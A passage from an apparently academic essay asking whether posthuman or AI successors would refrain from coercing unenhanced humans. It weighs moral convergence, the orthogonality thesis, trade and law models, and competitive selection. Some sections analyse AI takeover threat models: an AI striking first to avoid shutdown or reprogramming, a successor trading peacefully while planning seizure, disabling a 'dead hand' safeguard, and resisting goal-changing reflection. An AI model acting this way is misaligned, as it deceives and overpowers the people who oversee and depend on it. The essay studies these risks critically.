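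Huemer's example closest to the case of successors is the end of the British Empire, which he attributes to British conscience and not to a lack of power. Unenhanced humans would likewise need a stronger party to give up control for moral reasons. But Britain was deep in debt after the Second World War, so it is hard to tell how much of its withdrawal came from conscience and how much from weakness. Forethought also points out that oppressed groups won much of their progress by protesting and striking, which the about 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day cannot do. Unenhanced humans could protest, but a strike would not put pressure on successors who did not need their work.

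### Evolution and the starting points of reasoning

Even a reliable trend among humans might not extend to other kinds of mind. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street starts from the premise that natural selection heavily influenced what people value. Ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not caring for children is objectively good. A realist then has to explain how this influence relates to the moral truths. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence for human values to match the truths. The realist could claim that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths, but Street thinks there is a better and simpler explanation, that certain values helped people reproduce. She concludes that there are no moral truths independent of the attitudes of those who make moral judgments.

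Street's argument matters here because reasoning about values has to start from some values. She accepts that culture and reflection have greatly changed people's judgments. But people reflect by testing some of their values against others, and evolution influenced all of these values. A more intelligent mind could test its values faster and more thoroughly without getting any closer to a truth independent of them. An AI that started from different values would have no particular reason to reach the same conclusions as a human.

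Huemer replies that evolution explains why people favour their own children, their own group and successful conquest, but not why they believe that all persons are moral equals, which runs against those biases. He adds that moral beliefs changed far too fast for natural selection to be the cause. The racial segregation laws of the American South ended in the 1960s, and no gene for racism disappeared in that decade. He is right about the timing, but Street does not need genes to explain every recent opinion. Someone who already cares about her neighbours, and learns that foreigners think and feel much as her neighbours do, may extend her concern to them for the sake of consistency. A realist can answer that consistency does not settle whether being foreign is a morally relevant difference, and that she must have seen by intuition that it is not. That may be so, but a machine that had never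 cared about any neighbours would have no concern to extend.

### Petersen's route from learning to ethics

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to derive ethics from intelligence without relying on human history. He starts from the premise, which Bostrom accepts, that programmers cannot fully specify a complex goal. Even the goal of making as many paperclips as possible leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can use because the machine has turned all the paper and people into clips. The machine therefore has to learn what its final goal is. Petersen takes from Hume a reason to think this is impossible. Learning means correcting oneself by some standard, and if the machine corrects its goal by a standard, that standard was its real final goal all along. If it changes its goal without a standard, it has not learned anything.

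Petersen answers that coherence can be the standard. People often start with a vague aim and work out what it means by fitting it together with their other aims and beliefs. He argues that a coherent agent must also cooperate with its later selves, and borrows an example from Street to show what happens when an agent doesn't. Hortense does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic, but knows she will be horrified when the day comes and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there.

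For software that can copy itself and exchange memories, no sharp line separates a later self from a descendant that shares its purpose. Petersen applies the same reasoning to the machine's human designers. Its purpose came from them, so it should make its goals cohere with theirs, which are tied to the goals of other humans. The machine ends up seeking coherence among everyone's goals, which he thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

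The early steps are stronger than the later ones. A machine that is unsure what its designers meant has good reason to study their goals as evidence. It could do so without adopting those goals, just as a translator can work out exactly what an author wanted without wanting it too. Two purposes can also be different without a sharp line between them, as day and night are. Petersen himself gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, and accepts that a machine with a simple, precisely specified goal might have nothing to learn. He does not rely on Korsgaard's shorter route either, because Allan Gibbard's counterexample of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to cause as much suffering as he can seems possible to him.

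### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Hume held that a belief, even one about ethics, does not move people to act unless they already have a suitable desire. According to the orthogonality thesis, which Heylighen rejects for language models, intelligence and final goals are likewise separate in artificial minds. Bostrom, who named the thesis, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He can therefore concede to Kant that perhaps a fully rational agent would see that it must not coerce people. A machine could lack the faculty needed to see this and still plan superbly, and its planning would make it dangerous.

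The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it defeats the claim that every superintelligence must be moral but leaves open how many would be. An article from Oxford University Press (2015) argues that superintelligence might develop from programs written to fight wars, exploit stock markets, prove theorems or comfort lonely people, and that it would be odd if such different minds all came to want the same things. Even if Kant was right about rational agents with conscious goals and plans, a machine might be extremely good at getting its way without being such an agent.

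Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that even humans can ask whether their goals are reasonable and morally defensible, which suggests that a superintelligence could too. Dung explains in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis needs a stronger claim, that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain which final goals a system has. The ability to ask whether a goal is defensible does not establish this claim. A scholar of religion, for example, can work out what a fast requires more accurately than most believers without fasting.

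Philosophers disagree about whether moral belief motivates by itself. Forethought argues that neither view makes it safe to expect good conduct. If moral belief does not motivate by itself, successors might agree that coercion is wrong and coerce people anyway, just as many people agree that they should give more to charity but do not. If it does, successors might avoid learning moral truths that would lead them to make sacrifices. This second possibility is a version of the argument for goal preservation. A machine that wanted only paperclips would have good reason to refuse reflection that would make it want to spare people, and that reason would grow stronger the more certain it was that the reflection would work.

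A successor that wanted to do whatever is right, as Yudkowsky said he did in 1999, could acquire the principle of non-coercion by reasoning, but could also lose it that way, depending on what the moral truths turned out to be. Philosophers call this wanting the good *de dicto*, as opposed to wanting particular things that happen to be good. Most transhumanists who oppose coercion probably want non-coercion itself, and would go on opposing coercion even if they heard a clever argument that morality required it. A successor that wanted the good *de dicto* would follow the argument.

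### Bostrom's dispositional account of posthuman values

A weaker kind of convergence does not require moral truths that hold for everyone. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) tries to explain how transhumanists can seek values beyond human understanding without giving up their own. He uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory that your values are whatever you would want to want if you knew them fully and had thought about them as clearly as you could. Someone who has never heard complex music might not want to hear a string quartet, or even want to want to. But if she would want to want it after hearing plenty of quartets and thinking clearly about them, then on this theory hearing quartets is already one of her values. Bostrom suggests that some posthuman ideals may already be ours in the same way, because of our current dispositions.

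On this view, a successor who outgrows an old human scruple has only discovered what she valued all along, so if non-coercion really was among her values, clearer thinking will confirm it. But if she becomes posthuman and starts to coerce people, someone could say that non-coercion had never been her value, since she dropped it once she was better informed. If that reply is always available, continuity of values is true by definition, and nobody can use it to predict what a posthuman will do.

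The account makes a real claim only if we can distinguish informing a person from altering her. If our listener comes to love quartets by hearing them, she does so because of dispositions she already had, which is not the case if a surgeon stimulates her brain until she loves whatever is playing. Lewis's theory concerns how the person as she is would respond to better acquaintance, so the surgeon's result does not show what she valued before. The posthuman case lies between these two. Bostrom says that humans may lack the faculties needed to become fully acquainted with posthuman values, so acquiring those faculties would mean changing the brain that judges the values. Some such changes might leave her other dispositions alone, as a new sense of hearing might, but nobody could check this by asking the changed person. Bostrom claims only that posthuman values *can* be our current values, which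 seems right but does not settle whether any particular successor's values would be.

Lewis's theory also carries a risk for people who refuse enhancement. A successor could tell an unenhanced man that he would want to want an implant if he fully understood it, and conclude that giving him one respects his values. The same inference is a danger for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal under which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more. Bostrom does not make this inference, and in the same essay he says that people should have the right to choose which enhancements they use, if any, and that some prefer to stay as they are. That right is a separate commitment, because Lewis's theory covers what is valuable for a person and leaves open whether anyone else may impose it.

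### How much agreement reflection would produce

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely, whether or not moral realism is true, that most people with power would come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good and would want to pursue it. If moral realism is true, the correct view would probably seem strange to most people, and they might not act on it. If it is false, people who reflect carefully can still reach different views. Even two converts to classical utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and suffering, would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

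People already agree widely on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but the essay warns that this is weak evidence of convergence, because such goods are useful for almost any purpose. Autonomy is a particular problem for the convergence argument. Someone who wants happiness and someone who wants to achieve things both value being left to run their own lives, since each knows best how to pursue their own goal. If a successor could deliver happiness directly, the person who wants happiness would no longer need autonomy to get it. People have also reflected very little so far, and their values could diverge as they reflect more. Two people who leave the same spot and walk 10 metres in any direction are at most 20 metres apart, but after 100 miles they could be 200 miles apart.

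Advice from superintelligent machines might help, because many moral disputes rest on factual mistakes that the machines could correct. Forethought doubts this would be enough. People could choose advisers who never question their basic outlook, as politicians do now, and might reject what their wiser selves would recommend. MacAskill had once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Arguments in the essay led him to raise this to between 5% and 10%. These figures are estimates of how good the future would be, not of the probability that successors would respect anyone's choices.

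The target in the essay is also much harder to reach than non-coercion. Reasoners who never agreed on the best use of a galaxy could still agree not to operate on people against their will. Not all successors would have to agree, either. The essay describes how a minority with strong moral views could trade with others who care less, so a few successors who valued human freedom might give the rest resources in return for leaving Earth alone. This would take only a small share of a galaxy's resources. But their concern for humans would also make them vulnerable to extortion. A successor indifferent to humans could threaten to mistreat people unless those who cared gave it resources, and they might lose most of what they had even if nobody carried out a threat.

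### A successor that could abolish suffering

Even if successors discover the moral truth and act on it, unenhanced humans are safe from coercion only if that truth forbids coercing them. Huemer's evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because the liberalism whose spread he documents opposes only *gratuitous* coercion. Several countries that abolished slavery and gave women the vote also introduced compulsory schooling and vaccination in the same period, and many liberals approved. A successor could be fully liberal in this sense and still coerce people when it had a good enough reason.

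Ending suffering might seem a good enough reason for coercion. Rubin (2008), in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?*, quotes David Pearce's view that suffering should be sought out and eliminated anywhere in the cosmos. Rubin imagines Pearce's rescuers arriving on Earth and offering to rebuild human psychology, which would probably alarm people. On Rubin's reading, Pearce would see that alarm as one more product of an evolutionary process that did not select for happiness. Rubin does not quote Pearce as proposing to treat people by force. But a successor that regarded refusal as a symptom could easily deny that the people refusing had the "mature, sound minds" that More's 2003 wording protects.

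Take a town of 1,000 people to whom a successor offers a safe treatment that permanently ends suffering. All but 50 accept. Some of the 50 refuse for religious reasons, some distrust the successor, and one is a widower who thinks that he ought to grieve. Say that each of them will suffer 10 units over the rest of their lives without the treatment, and that forcing it on them would cause each 2 units of fear and pain before it took effect. A utilitarian successor that counted only suffering would compare

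50 × 10 = 500 units if it leaves them alone

50 × 2 = 100 units if it forces them

and would treat them by force. Among present-day humans a utilitarian would add further costs, because compulsion frightens everyone else. If each of the other 950 people suffered 0.5 units from living under a power that did such things, that would add 475, and the total of 575 would favour leaving the 50 alone. But those 950 people have had the treatment and can no longer suffer from fear. The treatment removes the cost that would normally lead a utilitarian to respect a refusal. The 50 would probably be glad afterwards as well, so nobody would be left to complain.

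Utilitarians who care about satisfying preferences, and not only about pleasure and pain, could reach the opposite answer if they counted each overridden refusal as a loss of more than 8 units, the difference between 10 and 2. They disagree about how much a preference counts after the treatment has removed it. Bostrom argues, more practically, that the record of central plans to create better people, from eugenics to Soviet totalitarianism, should make everyone wary of collective decisions about human modification. That record is good evidence about human planners, but a successor with a long history of safe treatments could reasonably reply that it is not evidence about successors.

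A successor convinced by Kant would instead regard the widower as a rational agent entitled to set his own ends. It could explain the treatment and offer it again each year, but could not administer it without his consent. Defenders of non-coercion have to accept that the 500 units of suffering would remain. The children of people who refuse are a harder case for them, because these children also suffer but have not refused treatment themselves. The principle in its usual form covers competent adults, so a Kantian would have to decide who may consent for a child.

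Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of Kantianism and consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism, agree about which acts are wrong. If so, a successor would not have to choose between them. On his account, both require following the rules that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Those rules depend on the facts, however. A rule against compulsory treatment that is best when doctors are fallible and patients live in fear may not be best when neither is true.

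Petersen's ethical machine would face the same difficulty, because making everyone's goals cohere could mean overruling the few that don't fit. Someone who accepted his 30% and thought an ethical superintelligence 70% likely to respect refusals would put the chance of non-coercion by this route at 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%.

A successor that was unsure which theory was correct might still leave the 50 alone. A person who refuses treatment this year can accept it next year, but once treatment has changed her motives, she may never again be able to want her old life back. This is a decent argument for patience, but it is strongest when waiting does little harm, and a utilitarian would answer that nobody can undo the year of suffering either.

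## The view that incentives, not values, would decide

In the last example, the safety of the widower who refused treatment depended on which moral theory the successor accepted. People seldom need to know each other's moral theories in ordinary life. A shopkeeper serves customers whose moral views he doesn't know, and few of them rob him, partly because the police would come and partly because they will want to shop there again. Some writers expect the same to hold between successors and unenhanced humans, so they look first at what a successor would gain or lose by coercing people. The optimists among them think law and trade would make peace worthwhile even for a successor with no scruples, while the pessimists think competition would favour the successors with the fewest scruples.

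### Law among people of unequal ability

Bostrom gives the hopeful version in the FAQ's entry on the threat to unaugmented humans. Modern societies have laws and institutions that stop groups of citizens from assaulting one another, and these work even though citizens differ greatly in strength and intelligence. Enhancement would widen a range of ability that is already wide. Bostrom thinks modified people would more likely form a continuum overlapping with the unmodified than become a separate, hostile species. He points out that the tallest 90% of the population could already, in principle, kill or enslave the shortest 10% by acting together, but they do not.

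The example works partly because height is a poor basis for an alliance. Tall people have little else in common, and anyone who joined would have to worry about being in the next shortest tenth. If people were enhanced to many different degrees, those in the middle would have the same worry. A woman with a modest memory implant has a reason to defend people without one if more enhanced people might turn on her next. But her support helps only while people like her are strong enough to matter to those at the top. The law restrains a heavyweight boxer because a dozen police officers can overpower him, and nobody within the present range of human ability is too strong for the police.

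Bostrom sees that this might change. For a single being or small group capable of taking over the planet, which would be the hardest kind of successor to restrain, he relies on values instead of law. He writes in the FAQ that its creator would have to make sure it had humane inclinations, and that a superintelligence should have friendliness to humans as its top goal.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about the values of future robots and too little about the law they will share with them. He compares living with robots to moving to another country. An emigrant wants a place where people will pay for his skills, goods are cheap and thieves are rare, and he hardly needs to know the inhabitants' moral opinions. Once robots became vastly more capable than people, humans would be more like pensioners retiring abroad. They would have little to sell, but they could live comfortably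 on their savings if the natives respected property. Hanson finds this hopeful because the robots would need some law to keep the peace among themselves. If the same law covered humans, robots that relied on it would have a reason to leave human savings alone.

The argument depends on the same law protecting both humans and their successors. A legal system can reliably protect its full members while excluding everyone else, and the members need not feel less secure as long as the line between the two groups is clear. If successors can easily tell who is an unenhanced human, a rule that allows only those humans' property to be taken threatens no successor. Bostrom's continuum would help because it would make the line hard to draw. Law may also be no easier to secure than values, since engineers who could build robots that reliably obeyed the law could presumably give them other values too.

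### Trade as a reason for peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by a lawyer and a philosopher, sets out the most detailed plan for a shared law. It proposes that AI systems of roughly human ability should have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injury. Under present law an AI is the property of the company that made it, and the company may shut it down or reprogram it. An AI with goals of its own would expect this and have a reason to attack first, and people who understood that would have a reason to attack before it did. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this prisoner's dilemma with invented payoffs. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end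 up worse off than if they had kept the peace.

A treaty would not help, because no court could enforce it after one side had destroyed or captured the courts. But courts could enforce small contracts. An AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either party could sue if the other failed to deliver. In the model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, and the exchanges can continue for as long as both sides survive. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than a successful surprise attack would have brought.

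This total ignores discounting, which counts later gains for less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say in a note that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. That is true only at very low discount rates. At a rate of r per exchange, an endless series of gains of 3 is worth about 3/r, which exceeds 5,000 only if r is below 0.06%. At 5% per exchange, the whole series is worth 60, so no number of exchanges could reach 5,000. The model can still work if exchanges are frequent. At 5% a year, 84 exchanges a year would be enough, and Salib and Goldstein expect human-AI contracts to number in the billions. But people's protection would then depend on how the yearly value of trade with them compares with the value of what an attacker could take.

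Even when trade is worth more than attack, each side still has to expect the other to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their solved game has two stable outcomes, lasting trade and mutual attack. If peace is worth V to each side, keeping it is the better choice only when the probability that the other side will also keep it exceeds

1,000 / (V − 4,000)

The trust required is about 17% when V is 10,000, 50% when V is 6,000, and 99.9% when V is 5,001, so a peace that is only slightly better than war needs almost complete trust. Legal rights could supply some of that trust, since each side would see the other routinely going to court.

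The model also requires that nobody know in advance when trade will end. If a successor could foresee the year human work would lose all its value, it would plan to attack then. People would therefore have a reason to act before that date, and the successor would have a reason to act earlier still. Salib and Goldstein's argument thus depends on human labour staying useful for a long and uncertain time, and they rely on comparative advantage to argue that it would. An AI whose research is worth 1,000 an hour loses 1,000 by spending an hour repairing its own cooling system, so it gains by hiring a person to do the repair for less than 1,000 in total, even if the person takes fifty hours. By this reasoning, a more capable AI would have more reason to hire help.

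They accept that this fails if the AI's time is effectively unlimited, or if it is short of an input that people need to stay alive, such as energy. They expect only a nearly omnipotent AI to have unlimited time, but software can be copied. If computing power were plentiful enough for another copy to cost 5 an hour, that copy could do the repair in an hour for 5. A person who needed fifty hours could then charge no more than 0.1 an hour, which might well be less than the cost of keeping her fed.

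Salib and Goldstein argue that merely giving an AI the right not to be shut down would not prevent conflict. The right makes the AI better off only by making its owner worse off, so the AI could expect the owner to withdraw the right later. A successor's promise not to coerce unenhanced humans has the same weakness. The successor has a reason to break the promise as soon as keeping it becomes inconvenient, unless it values non-coercion for its own sake or gains something from people that it would lose by coercing them.

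### Creatures too weak to resist

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist, or make anyone feel their resentment, however badly they were treated. He thought common humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could have no property that we were bound to respect. In Hume's words, "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". On his account, rules of property exist because they are useful to people who would otherwise harm one another, so the strong would have no use for such rules in dealing with creatures who could not harm them.

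If unenhanced humans were in this position, Hanson's pensioners would keep their savings only as long as someone felt kindly towards them. Gentleness is worth having, but it allows coercion. A gentle owner has his dog vaccinated and neutered without its consent, and a gentle successor might cure the widower of his grief without asking him. The principle of non-coercion requires the restraint that Hume assigns to justice, which binds the stronger party even when it means well.

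Hume thought some groups only seemed this helpless. He said that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted Europeans to see them as this helpless and to abandon both justice and humanity. He thought women could usually break up men's alliance against them by influencing individual men. Unenhanced humans might have similar influence if the successors included their children and old friends. That would be less likely if the successors were machines.

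In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the book on More's reading list, David Gauthier developed the idea of justice as mutual advantage into a full contractarian theory, which treats morality as a bargain. He wanted to show that self-interested people have good reason to keep bargains even when they could gain by cheating. People can tell to some extent whom they can trust, so those who reliably keep their word get offers of cooperation that cheats do not. It is therefore rational to become someone who keeps bargains with others who do the same. Among people of similar abilities, this gives non-coercion a solid basis without any appeal to sympathy.

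Gauthier thought that cooperation benefits everyone only when the parties' abilities are roughly equal or complement one another. Otherwise, he allowed, one party might gain most by coercing the other, and his theory would then give it no reason to refrain. His account of trust would also fail. A successor could probably tell very accurately whether a human meant to keep a bargain, but the human might have no idea what the successor intended. If people cannot distinguish a trustworthy successor from a deceitful one, it gains nothing from them by being trustworthy. A transhumanist who holds the principle of non-coercion purely on Gauthier's grounds should expect a sufficiently powerful version of herself to give it up.

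A contractarian could answer that a successor might treat humans well to earn the trust of other successors. One commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about humanity's prospects under superintelligent AI, suggests that AIs might preserve humans to show possible aliens, or their own later versions, that they can be trusted. This incentive would remain even if humans were no longer useful. But it requires observers who can check how the successor behaves and who care how it treats the weak. An observer with Gauthier's views would not consider a successor untrustworthy for coercing those who have nothing to offer.

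The essay's own argument does not depend on trade. It assumes that fully developed superintelligences would have no practical use for people, and presents this as partly reassuring. Farm animals suffer because farmers extract something valuable from them, whereas nobody would have a motive to exploit useless humans. Preserving humanity would also take very few resources, so AIs that had absorbed even slight goodwill from human writing might do it. Other commenters reply that people would not survive if they were even a little less valuable to the AIs than other uses of the same resources.

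Even if the balance held, a successor with only slight goodwill would preserve people in whatever way took the fewest resources. In the discussion, the essay's defence of its argument includes the suggestion that this might mean digitising everyone and reconstructing them when it was more convenient. People who had refused uploading would still exist in some form, but the successor would have overridden the choice that morphological freedom protects. The resources needed to honour refusals therefore matter separately from those needed to keep people alive, because a successor might be willing to provide only the latter.

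### What happens as seizure gets cheaper

Suppose that trade with a town of unenhanced humans is worth 1 a year to a successor, for ever, and that the successor discounts future gains at 5% a year. The whole stream is worth

1 / 0.05 = 20

to it today. Seizing the town would end the trade, so seizure pays only if what the successor gains from it, minus what it costs, exceeds 20. Say that the town's land and power stations are worth 50. If taking them would cost 40 in weapons, damage and trouble with other successors, the net gain is 10 and the successor does better to go on trading. At a cost of 30 the two options are equal. At a cost of 10, seizure brings 40, twice as much as trade.

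Technology might gradually lower the cost of seizure. If the cost starts at 40 and falls by 5% a year, seizure becomes more profitable than permanent trade in the sixth year, but the successor would do better still to wait. Another year of peace brings 1 from trade and saves 10% of the cost, half because the weapons get cheaper and half because the successor keeps the money for a year. Going without the town's 50 for that year costs it 2.5, at 5%. Waiting is therefore more profitable until the cost falls below 15, in the twentieth year. For nearly fourteen years, the townspeople would have a peaceful and apparently satisfied trading partner that already intended to take everything they owned. Its values would be the same throughout, so the townspeople could infer little from its good behaviour in the first nineteen years about what it would do in the twentieth.

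The patience that More expected of people with very long lives does make trade worth more, since at a discount rate of 1% the same stream is worth 100. But it makes the town's assets worth more as well. If land and power stations worth 50 at a 5% rate yield 2.5 a year, the successor gains 1.5 a year by taking them and giving up the trade. Seizure beats permanent trade whenever its one-off cost is below

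(2.5 − 1) / r

which is 30 at a rate of 5% and 150 at a rate of 1%. A patient successor would pay five times as much for the town as an impatient one. Patience favours peace only when people produce more for the successor each year than it could get from their land and energy without them.

Rapid growth could matter more than patience. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, repeats Hanson's estimate that an economy of superhuman minds might double every month, or even every week. A successor that could double its resources monthly by reinvesting them would value trade worth a steady 1 a year at only about 0.12, or roughly six weeks' trade. Land and machinery that it could reinvest at once would still be worth 50. Trade with humans would keep its value only if it grew nearly as fast as the rest of the successor's economy.

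The townspeople could try to make seizure less rewarding. Salib and Goldstein mention the possibility of a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy whatever the AIs wanted if they took over. If it reliably destroyed 45 of the town's 50, the successor could gain at most 5 by seizing the town, so it would do better to keep trading, which is worth 20. But the successor would have good reason to try to disable such a system. It could also invoke the exception for self-protection in More's 2003 wording.

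The prospect of a destructive war prevents fighting more reliably than it prevents coercion, so a theory that predicts peace between successors and humans does not necessarily predict non-coercion. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, humans and AIs each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both are better off with any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. Now suppose that a successor would win 99% of the time and that the war would destroy only 1%. The successor can expect about 98% of everything from fighting and the humans about 1%, which leaves about 1% to bargain over. Both sides still have a reason to settle, but the humans get only 1% or 2%, and they accept it because of what would happen if they refused. By Nozick's definition that is coercion, since the successor gets its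 way with a threat. It could also demand that everyone accept a neural implant, and humans would comply without a war for the same reason.

### Selection against scruples

The discussion so far has assumed a successor that coerces people when it is profitable. Some successors might refuse to coerce however profitable it was, but on the pessimistic version of the view, they will lose ground to those that do not refuse. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines a population of uploads that can copy and edit themselves. Some spend part of their time on things that people value for their own sake, such as humour, friendship and art, while others devote themselves entirely to earning and copying. If the valued activities no longer help anyone compete, the second group will eventually own nearly everything. In a bleaker variant, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking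 to standard modules, until there is a highly advanced economy with nobody conscious in it. Either result could come about without anyone wanting it. Bostrom is concerned here more with what makes life worth living than with coercion, but competition could eliminate a refusal to coerce just as it could eliminate humour, if refusing put successors at a disadvantage.

Hanson described the economics of such a society ten years earlier in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), published in the extropians' journal. An employer who can copy a trained worker for the price of the hardware will not pay much more than that price, so wages fall towards the cost of running one more copy. Uploads willing to work on those terms multiply, and the rest become a small minority. *The Age of Em* (2016) expands the argument to book length and describes a population made up mostly of copies of a few unusually productive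 people. Humans who own enough shares in the new economy can still live well, like the pensioners in his argument about law. Hanson regrets much less about this world than Bostrom does.

Non-coercion could easily be expensive there. Imagine two clans of uploads that compete for the same contracts. The first lets any copy refuse an alteration to its mind. The second edits copies that become tired or start asking for holidays, and so gets slightly more work from each unit of computing power. The clans begin with half of all resources each, and the first loses 2% a year relative to the second. After a century its holdings are

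0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

times those of its rival, which gives it 0.13 / 1.13, or about 12% of the total. After two centuries it has less than 2%. Members of the first clan may hold to the principle as firmly as ever, with no drift at all in their values, but by then a typical upload belongs to a clan that rejects it.

The scrupulous clan may not be getting poorer. If its rival grows by 5% a year, the first clan still grows by about 2.9%, and after a century it is more than seventeen times as rich. Its members could live very well and still protect some unenhanced humans. But the rival would then have seven or eight times its resources and might be able to take what it has. Growth also has to stop eventually if matter and energy are limited. Hutter describes a society of software minds that expands by turning more and more matter into computers. Biological humans soon compete with it for resources.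 Because they are less intelligent, they can probably only flee, and eventually it expands too fast for them to escape. If the society instead improved a fixed amount of hardware, Hutter thinks outsiders could watch it from a safe distance.

The clan's loss matters partly because it recurs every year. Leaving unenhanced humans alone, by contrast, might require a successor to give up only a fixed amount, such as the use of one planet. If the first clan gave up a thousandth of its starting resources and then grew as fast as its rival, it would hold 49.97% of the total at the end of every century. Competition would put little pressure on successors to abandon this restraint. It would put much more pressure on them to abandon a general refusal to coerce, which also governs how they treat their copies, their workers and each other. Successors could therefore abandon non-coercion among themselves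 and still spare humans out of habit or sentiment, though a policy with no principle behind it might not last.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Companies, governments and cultural institutions have served human interests partly because they depended on humans. Firms needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems could gradually take over these roles, each replacement would make sense to whoever ordered it, and institutions that kept their people would lose out to those that replaced them. Institutions would then have less and less reason to respond to what people wanted. People who lost influence in one area could not rely on another to restore it, because the economy, the state and culture shape each other. For instance, a state that drew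 its revenue from automated industry would have less to fear from citizens protesting about their wages.

Much of this could happen without anyone breaking More's rule. Suppose that AI-run companies buy farmland at the market price for data centres, and food becomes more expensive. A man whose work no longer pays for his food learns that firms will hire him if he has an implant that triples his output. No firm has threatened him, and if the existing market is Nozick's baseline, each has only made him an offer. Yet he has about as much real choice as if one had threatened him. Optimists answer that such an economy would be rich enough for everyone to live on dividends, welfare payments or gifts, so he could turn the implant down. The economy could plausibly produce enough for that, but he would then depend on property rights or generosity, which Hume thought the strong would grant only as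 a favour.

### Stopping the race or copying the winner

Bostrom's remedy for the race is a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or, in principle, even a shared moral code strong enough to enforce itself. A singleton could tax or forbid whatever gave ruthless uploads their advantage, so the scrupulous clan would no longer fall behind. The FAQ had already called for a world order that could prevent arms races. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AIs might arrange something similar for themselves: if they were competent and coordinated enough to prevent unwanted changes in their descendants' values, whatever slight goodwill they started with could last indefinitely.

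Extropians would dislike this remedy. Max More writes that they want neither to rule others nor to be ruled, and a world authority that decides which minds may reproduce conflicts with his network of autonomous agents. Establishing one would probably take a good deal of coercion. A singleton would end the pressure of competition, but it would also have no rivals to fear and perhaps no need for anything humans could trade. Its treatment of humans would depend only on its values, or on those of whoever controlled it. Anyone who hopes for a singleton because incentives are dangerous therefore still needs goal preservation or moral convergence as a reason to trust it.

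The other reply is that scrupulous agents can win the race. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sets it out in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). If an agent with bad values has a good strategy for gaining long-term influence, an agent with other values and similar resources can usually adopt the same strategy. Suppose the ruthless clan grows faster because it saves more and spends nothing on art. A patient clan that loved art could also save now and spend on art once the race was over. Selection would then favour patience and competence, and would have little effect on what the winners did with their resources. Christiano calls this an assumption because he thinks it could fail, and he lists several ways it might.

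The reply works less well for non-coercion than for art. A clan can postpone its concerts, but if it postpones its refusal to edit its workers, it edits them in the meantime. A clan that keeps to the refusal can copy only the part of the winning strategy that involves no coercion. Copying that part helps a great deal if it provides most of the rival's advantage, but changes little if most of the advantage comes from forced editing. Suppose 1.9 points of the rival's 2% advantage come from harder saving and better planning, and only 0.1 from forced editing. The scrupulous clan copies the saving and planning, and falls behind by 0.1% a year. It then holds about 47.5% of all resources after a century, instead of 12%, and about 27% after a thousand years.

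A clan that saw non-coercion as a goal for the world rather than a rule for its own conduct might go further, editing its workers as ruthlessly as its rival did until it had won, and then freeing everyone. In theory, this strategy leads to the least coercion in the long run, and a patient successor might find it persuasive. But the workers would have served their whole lives without consent, for a freedom that came after them. The clan would also have spent those generations promoting its best editors, and they would have to decide when the race was over.

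## The view that successors would keep the principle but not apply it to us

A successor could sincerely hold the principle of non-coercion and still coerce unenhanced humans, even if it had no rivals and nothing to gain, because it might think the principle does not cover them. People already make such exceptions. A father who holds down a three-year-old for a vaccination does not believe he is violating her morphological freedom. Courts appoint guardians for adults with advanced dementia, and vets neuter cats. Most of the people who do these things oppose coercion, but they think the principle protects only competent persons. In their view, the child is not yet competent and the cat is not a person. A successor could apply the same two tests and conclude that ordinary adults fail one of them.

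How others may treat them depends on which test they fail. The toddler counts for as much as her father does, so he may override her only for her own good or to protect other people. Most people think the cat has a lower moral status, the standing that makes a being's interests or rights matter for their own sake, and many infer that people may use animals for human benefit. The philosopher Daniel Wikler has argued that enhanced people might be entitled to treat everyone else like the toddler, and the philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that they might be entitled to treat everyone else like the cat.

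### Wikler's argument about competence

Wikler's argument appeared in the collection *Human Enhancement*. Bostrom and Savulescu (2008), in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, their introduction to the book, summarise it, and Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes it at length. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People differ greatly in mental ability. Egalitarians do not deny this. They claim that all competent adults should have the same civic status.
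2. Societies withhold part of that status from adults with moderate or severe mental impairments. They may bar them from voting or from making certain financial decisions, and may even restrict their movements.
3. Competence depends partly on surroundings. People with mild impairments may not seem dull to themselves on certain farms, but become incompetent when they move to a city, because the majority has arranged city life to suit itself.
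4. If enhancement made enough people much cleverer, they would arrange society to suit themselves, and today's normal adults would be like the farm worker in the city.
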